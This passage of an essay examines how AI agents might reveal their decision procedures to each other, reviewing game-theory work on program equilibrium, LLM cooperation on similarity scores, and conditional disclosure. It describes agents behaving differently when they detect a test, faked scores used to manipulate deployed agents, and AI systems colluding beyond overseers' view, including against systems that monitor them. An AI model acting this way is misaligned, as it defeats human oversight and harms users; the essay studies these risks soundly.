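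García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, show how hand-picking strategies can affect a model's results. Many models of repeated games include only Tit for Tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. When García and Traulsen added all the other strategies that respond to the opponent's last move, cooperation became somewhat less common, because the usual three, two of which are cooperative, had favoured it. They recommend including every strategy of comparable complexity and letting evolution determine which ones matter.

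The eight programs don't meet this standard. A program that tests its opponent against CooperateBot and DefectBot can get four combinations of results, and it can respond to each by cooperating or defecting, which makes sixteen possible rules. The pool includes only five of them: CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, OBot and DBot. (EBot uses a third test.) Adding strictly dominated programs leaves the equilibria unchanged, which is how Duclaux and colleagues defend a small pool, but DupocTrollBot shows that a program with no advantage over CooperateBot can still change where a population ends up.

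PrudentBot is missing too, and its effect would depend on whether the undecided proofs exist. If they do, PrudentBot scores 3 against CooperateBot, 2 against DupocBot and 0 against TitForTatBot, so it would spread through a cooperative population whenever CooperateBots outnumbered TitForTatBots by more than two to one. If they don't, PrudentBot also scores 0 against DupocBot, and when rare it does no better than DefectBot.

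Replicator dynamics also leaves out chance and new mutations. In a finite population, the shares of the surviving cooperators would drift, as with Danielson's conditional and unconditional cooperators. Once CooperateBots exceeded two thirds of the population, a mutant defector could spread.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, because a harmless newcomer lets in another strategy that couldn't have invaded by itself. They explain that in long repeated games with no limit on the possible strategies, every equilibrium can be invaded this way, however sophisticated its strategies are, so populations keep moving between cooperation and defection. They argue that the level of cooperation then depends mostly on which mutations occur and how often. The runs with eight programs can't measure the effect of mutation,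 because a program that has died out never returns.

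## What AI systems could reveal to each other

The programs in these worlds are short, and each one's text contains its whole disposition. An AI agent built on a language model has more parts. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, turn the text it receives into the text it writes. Ordinary code passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. The deployer adds written instructions, and the agent may keep notes from earlier tasks. J. V. Howard counted stored data as part of a program, and by that rule the weights, code, instructions and any notes all belong to the agent's decision procedure.

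None of the things an AI system could show another meets all three conditions of strong transparency by itself.

| What the agent shows | Is it the whole procedure? | Is it what acts? | Can a reader work out the move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | No, the model makes most of the choices | Only if the owner can prove it | For the parts outside the model |
| Weights | Not without the instructions and notes | Only if the owner can prove it | By running them, rarely by studying them |
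| Instructions | No | The model may not follow them | Roughly |
| A published account of how the model should behave | No | It states an aim, which training may miss | Roughly |
| Written reasoning | No | In part, since a model can also reason without writing | Often, if it arrives before the move |
| Test records | No | Only if the same system took the tests | If the agent acts in the game as it did in the tests |

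### Reading weights and running them

An AI system's weights come closest to showing its disposition, because they largely determine what it does. But few readers could learn much from them. According to Levine, current training methods produce systems that even their own engineers often can't understand, except by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. When AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, in July 2026, investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so these transcripts are becoming less complete.

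Another AI system might read weights better than an engineer can. Language models already understand each other's code fairly well, but a network's commitments may be spread through its weights rather than stated in any line of code. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, think it is unclear whether independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different developers may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

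An agent that can't interpret another agent's weights can still run them, as the simulators in the tournaments ran each other's programs. The run is a good guide to the other agent's behavior only if it includes that agent's real instructions and notes. A language model's output is also usually partly random, so the agent needs many runs to estimate how likely each response is.

Most outsiders get much less than this. Duclaux and colleagues give the examples of a deployed model that others can question but whose internals they cannot inspect, and agents that know little more about each other than that they come from the same company or model family.

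### Proving which system is running

In a tournament, the organiser runs the text that everyone has read. Outside tournaments, an agent's owner runs it and could show others one agent while running another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who deploy agents may misstate which agent they are running or what data it uses. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the same problem as an obstacle to using the programs they designed.

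Cryptography offers a partial remedy. A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output, and a proof of learning shows that a model came from a particular training run. Hammond and colleagues list both among the tools researchers should develop for monitoring agents without exposing private data.

In a one-shot game, even a perfect proof of inference reaches the other player after both have moved, because it concerns an output that already exists. It can expose a cheat, but it protects the victim only if someone checks the proofs before the moves count. It also leaves the third condition unmet, because a player can know which model is running without knowing what it will do.

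### Agents that may be in a test

Test records are easier to interpret, because the reader only has to look at what the agent did. But an agent can behave differently outside the tests, and the reader can't detect this from the records. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) imagine a regulator who puts copies of trading agents into a simulated stock exchange and fines them real money if they use a forbidden strategy. An agent that can't tell whether it is in the simulation or the real exchange may conclude that it does better on average by avoiding the strategy in both.

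They apply the idea to a game about trust. Player 1 can give $10 to Player 2, and the money triples on the way. Player 2 then decides how much of the $30 to return. Player 2 has no reason to return anything, so Player 1 gives nothing. Now suppose that Player 1 sometimes simulates Player 2 first, and gives the money only if the simulation returns $15. The rest of the time, Player 1 gives it on trust. If Player 2 always answers in the same way, then:

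- returning $15 leaves it with $15 every time;
- keeping everything leaves it with $30 if Player 1 didn't simulate it and with nothing if Player 1 did.

Returning the money is better for Player 2 if Player 1 simulates more than half the time. But a Player 2 that can recognise the simulation will return $15 in the simulation and keep all $30 in the real game.

DiGiovanni and Clifton guard against this in their design. Their programs simulate each other in a long chain, like Oesterheld's grounded program, and each uses random numbers tied to its place in the chain. The design hides that place from the program, so it can't detect whether it is being simulated.

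### Telling models how similar they are

A much smaller disclosure than code or weights might be enough. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine language models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs, and each received a single number describing its similarity to the other agent. Each model read in its prompt that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 60 per cent similar to its own, meaning how similarly the two reasoned and reached conclusions about the same problem. The prompt also included the information that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and that the other agent had seen the same information.

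Kundu and colleagues tried similarity scores from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, running ten trials at each score. At this stage the scores weren't based on any measurement. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Model | What happened as the score rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from full defection to full cooperation |
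| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Made the same change over several scores |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from full defection to full cooperation |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reached 70 per cent cooperation at a score of 80, then fell back to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rose |

The first six models reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent.

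The models' written reasoning helps to explain the differences. At a score of 100 per cent, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude both argued that defection is better whatever the other player does, that the other player would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. This is how a causal reasoner answers the old argument that identical reasoners should cooperate. The models that cooperated mostly calculated that cooperating would earn them more points, and seldom mentioned the players' joint total.

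They didn't all make the same calculation, however. A score of 60 per cent can mean at least two things:

- The other agent makes the same choice as I do with probability 0.6, and otherwise decides independently and defects. Cooperating then earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and defecting earns 1.
- The other agent makes the same choice as I do with probability 0.6, and otherwise makes the opposite one. Cooperating again earns 1.2, but defecting earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

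Cooperation is worthwhile above 50 per cent on the first reading and above 75 per cent on the second, which is the figure from Rapoport's argument. Both thresholds can describe the same opponent, because an agent that copies me half the time and otherwise tosses a coin will match my move 75 per cent of the time. Kundu and colleagues found the first reading more often, but a few models used the second. For scores between the two thresholds, cooperation is worthwhile on the first reading but not on the second, which may partly explain why the models switched at different scores.

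The prompt's wording also mattered. An early version gave only the model's percentage similarity to its opponent, which the models interpreted in different ways. When Kundu and colleagues later described the same scores as differences, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero.

### Why the threshold is one half

Kundu and colleagues build an equilibrium concept on the first reading. Suppose both players use the same strategy and one of them considers switching. That player expects the other to make the same switch with probability *b*, and otherwise to keep the original strategy. The original strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no switch looks profitable given that expectation.

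When *b* is 0, nobody else switches, and this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the players are exact copies, and they have to choose whatever is best for each of them if both do it. For values in between, the threshold with Howard's payoffs takes two steps:

1. Start from mutual defection, where each player gets 1. A player who switches to cooperating expects 2*b* + 0 × (1 − *b*) = 2*b*. This is an improvement if *b* is above one half.
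2. Start from mutual cooperation, where each gets 2. A player who switches to defecting expects 1 × *b* + 3(1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b*. This is an improvement if *b* is below one half.

Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only if the similarity is at least one half. It is the only equilibrium above one half, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium below one half.

In this game, the threshold is the cooperator's loss (1) divided by the other player's gain (2), or 50 per cent. The learners in Todorov and colleagues' study began to cooperate at a coupling set by the same ratio. When Kundu and colleagues raised the other player's gain to 5 and then to 10, the predicted threshold fell to 20 and then 10 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma also began cooperating at lower scores, and cooperated almost fully from scores of between 10 and 30 per cent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10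 leaves the ratio unchanged, and it barely changed the models' behaviour. At its highest reasoning effort setting, Gemini switched at exactly 50 per cent.

The fit was worse with three players. In the public-goods game that Kundu and colleagues used, the predicted threshold is again one half, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time. Some games have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of *b*.

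Kundu and colleagues use the concept to describe how models decide, and leave open whether a rational agent should decide that way. A causal reasoner would reject this way of deciding, because the model's choice doesn't change the score in the prompt. Models may be becoming more open to evidential reasoning, though. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to view it more favourably.

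### A score that changes with the policy

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and others, 2023), which Kundu and colleagues build on, describes a setting in which even a causal reasoner has a reason to cooperate. Each player submits a policy, and each policy then observes how much the two differ. Submitting a less cooperative policy changes that observation, and therefore what the other policy does.

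In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold and submits a policy that cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate.

If Row lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so Row cooperates 80 per cent of the time and Column 90 per cent. The example's payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, with 3 for mutual cooperation, and Row's average falls from 3 to 2.9. Row defects twice as often as Column, but each of Column's defections lowers Row's payoff by 3, while each of Row's own raises it by only 1. With Howard's payoffs, Row's average would not change.

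The paper also proves that a single number is enough to sustain any payoffs that give each player at least their threat point, provided the number measures the right thing. The proof uses a signal that indicates only whether the two policies are the intended pair, so it is another form of self-recogniser.

Learning such policies was harder. Two policies that started at random and repeatedly adapted to each other generally ended up defecting. The researchers then pretrained policies to cooperate with their own copies and to make the best reply to random opponents. When these policies later learned against each other, they found partly cooperative equilibria. The small networks of Todorov and colleagues likewise needed a response to the other player built in first.

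### Scores that measure the wrong thing

A language model can't tell where a score in its prompt came from. In a further experiment, Kundu and colleagues told the models which test had supposedly produced the score. The tests included an exam of expert knowledge, a set of moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire and a set of problems like Newcomb's. Two other tests compared sequences of coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process had generated, so their scores held no information about either agent.

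The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to high scores even when these came from coins and dice. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated such scores as noise, but they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. People can be influenced in a similar way. Kundu and colleagues cite a study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

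A similarity score used like this is a green beard that can be faked, because anyone can write a high number into a prompt. Kundu and colleagues warn that false scores could manipulate deployed agents, and they advise against using scores that the agents can't verify. They also note that publishing such tricks may make later tests less reliable, once models become familiar with them.

The researchers then measured similarity properly for five of the models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. The first method counted how often two models gave the same answer. In the second, each model read the other's answers and reasoning and estimated how similar they were. The two methods disagreed most on the exam of expert knowledge, where the models often gave different answers but still judged each other to be similar.

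| Test behind the score | Average payoff, counting matching answers | Average payoff, models judging each other |
|---|---|---|
| Expert exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Problems like Newcomb's | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questionnaire | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Mutual defection would average 1 and mutual cooperation 2, so most of these scores led to a good deal of cooperation, but the averages don't show who benefited. The highest average in any version of the experiment was 1.8, when the models judged each other's personality answers from the explanations alone. Four models that always cooperated and one that always defected would produce that average. GPT 5.4 mini had defected at every score in the first experiment, so it may well have been exploiting the models that trusted it.

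Two models' agreement on a test may have little to do with how they play the game. A developer could train a model to give the expected answers about morality and personality and still defect in the game. The theorem of Duclaux and colleagues on undetectable deviations implies that a score such a model can match gives a causal reasoner no grounds for cooperating.

### Whether agents would choose to disclose

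If agents could prove their dispositions to each other in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a conditional cooperator would benefit from doing so, but Danielson's unconditional cooperator would do better to hide its disposition from the agents that exploit it.

Silence may not hide much, though. If the players with the most favourable information reveal it, others will think worse of anyone who stays silent. Those with the next most favourable information then have a reason to reveal theirs, and so on down to the least favourable. Because of this process, which economists call unravelling, the ability to disclose can hurt someone who would prefer privacy. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies people dealing with a more powerful party that would use the information to leave them with the least they would accept. In some equilibria, these people end up worse off than if they had no evidence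 to show.

Unravelling can also fail to happen, and the losses can be large. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example about two countries close to war over a territory. In an illustrative version, the territory is worth 1, and each country loses 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 wins 70 per cent of the time if its army is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak, so a strong Country 2 will accept no share below 0.6 and a weak one no share below 0.2. Country 1 thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the army is strong, so it does best by offering 0.2, which leads to war if the army is in fact strong. Country 1 then expects 0.2 from the fighting and Country 2 expects 0.6, so together they lose 0.2 of the territory's value.

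A strong Country 2 could prevent the war by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and Country 1 would then attack there. Country 1 wouldn't attack either place on a guess, because it would lose more by guessing wrong than it would gain by guessing right. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the countries fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's proposed solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device that reveals that side's secrets only if the other side's device will also reveal its secrets and keep to an agreed plan. Here the plan could be that a strong Country 2 gets 0.7 of the territory, while Country 1 gets 0.3 and doesn't attack the weak point. Both countries then do better than they would by fighting. A country that submits any other device learns nothing and faces punishment.

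They prove that such devices can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player, whatever its secret, at least what it could expect if the others punished it without revealing their own secrets. These include every outcome in which no player could do better without another doing worse. Ordinary disclosure can't always guarantee such outcomes.

The devices in the proof recognise each other by exact identity, so they are as brittle as self-recognisers. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a version based on the grounded program, which simulates the other players to check whether they disclose and whether they cooperate.

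Software poses a further difficulty because showing the source code may give the secrets away before any condition applies. An AI system's weak points might include inputs that make it misbehave, and anyone with the weights could search for them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two ways around this. Developers could keep the code for the agent's strategy separate from its private data and show only the strategy. Or each agent could put a copy of itself into a sealed computer, where the copies read each other in full and report back only what both sides' devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the computer would delete its contents. Hammond and colleagues note that an AI system could also commit itself to erasing what it has seen, whereas human inspectors can't reliably forget.

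### Whether AI systems should be able to read each other

Conitzer and Oesterheld give a case in which almost everyone would want AI systems to be readable. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of their own town at 3. If each fund cares nothing for the other's streets, the outcomes in thousands of units are these:

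| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 cleans its streets |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 1 gives to climate | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| Fund 1 cleans its streets | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

Subtracting 20 from each number and dividing by 10 gives Howard's table. Both funds clean their streets, although both would prefer that neither did. If AI systems manage the funds and donors insist that the code be published, each fund can make its climate donation conditional on the other's program.

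Giving agents almost the same goals as their users wouldn't be enough to solve such problems. In another of Conitzer and Oesterheld's examples, two agents each provide half of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 if it provides the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both provide 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, which gives the other a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is 0 each, where both agents get 2 and their users get the worst possible service.

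Hammond and colleagues note that scholars widely regard uncertainty about what the other side will do and the inability to make a believable commitment to peace as major causes of costly conflict. Agents that can read each other could reduce both. But the research is still mostly theoretical, and Hammond and colleagues call building practical systems an important open problem.

The ability to make binding commitments makes an agent's threats believable as well as its promises. In the game of Chicken, for example, the player who visibly can't give way gets the better outcome. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents could use this ability for extortion, and that a commitment nobody can override is dangerous if it rests on a mistake.

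The other danger is that agents may cooperate when people need them not to. Customers depend on sellers competing, and some AI safety methods depend on one system checking another. Hammond and colleagues call this unwanted cooperation collusion. Collusion doesn't require transparency. After German petrol stations began to use pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. Levine worries that agents that are transparent to each other could collude in ways that people can neither match nor detect.

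That worry is partly about who else can read what the agents read. If their overseers can, they have some chance of noticing a harmful agreement, but they have none if only the agents understand the channel. Greater openness between AI systems therefore seems safer when people share in it, although Levine's account of how little engineers understand their own models suggests that this will be hard to arrange.

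No general rule for or against letting agents read each other fits all these cases. Two petrol stations deciding whether to keep prices high can face the same payoff table as the two charitable funds, and the same programs would let either pair cooperate. But when the stations cooperate, their customers pay higher prices, and that loss doesn't appear in the table. Duclaux and colleagues propose treating what agents can learn about each other as something a designer controls. The designer could then let the funds read each other's code and prevent the stations from doing so.
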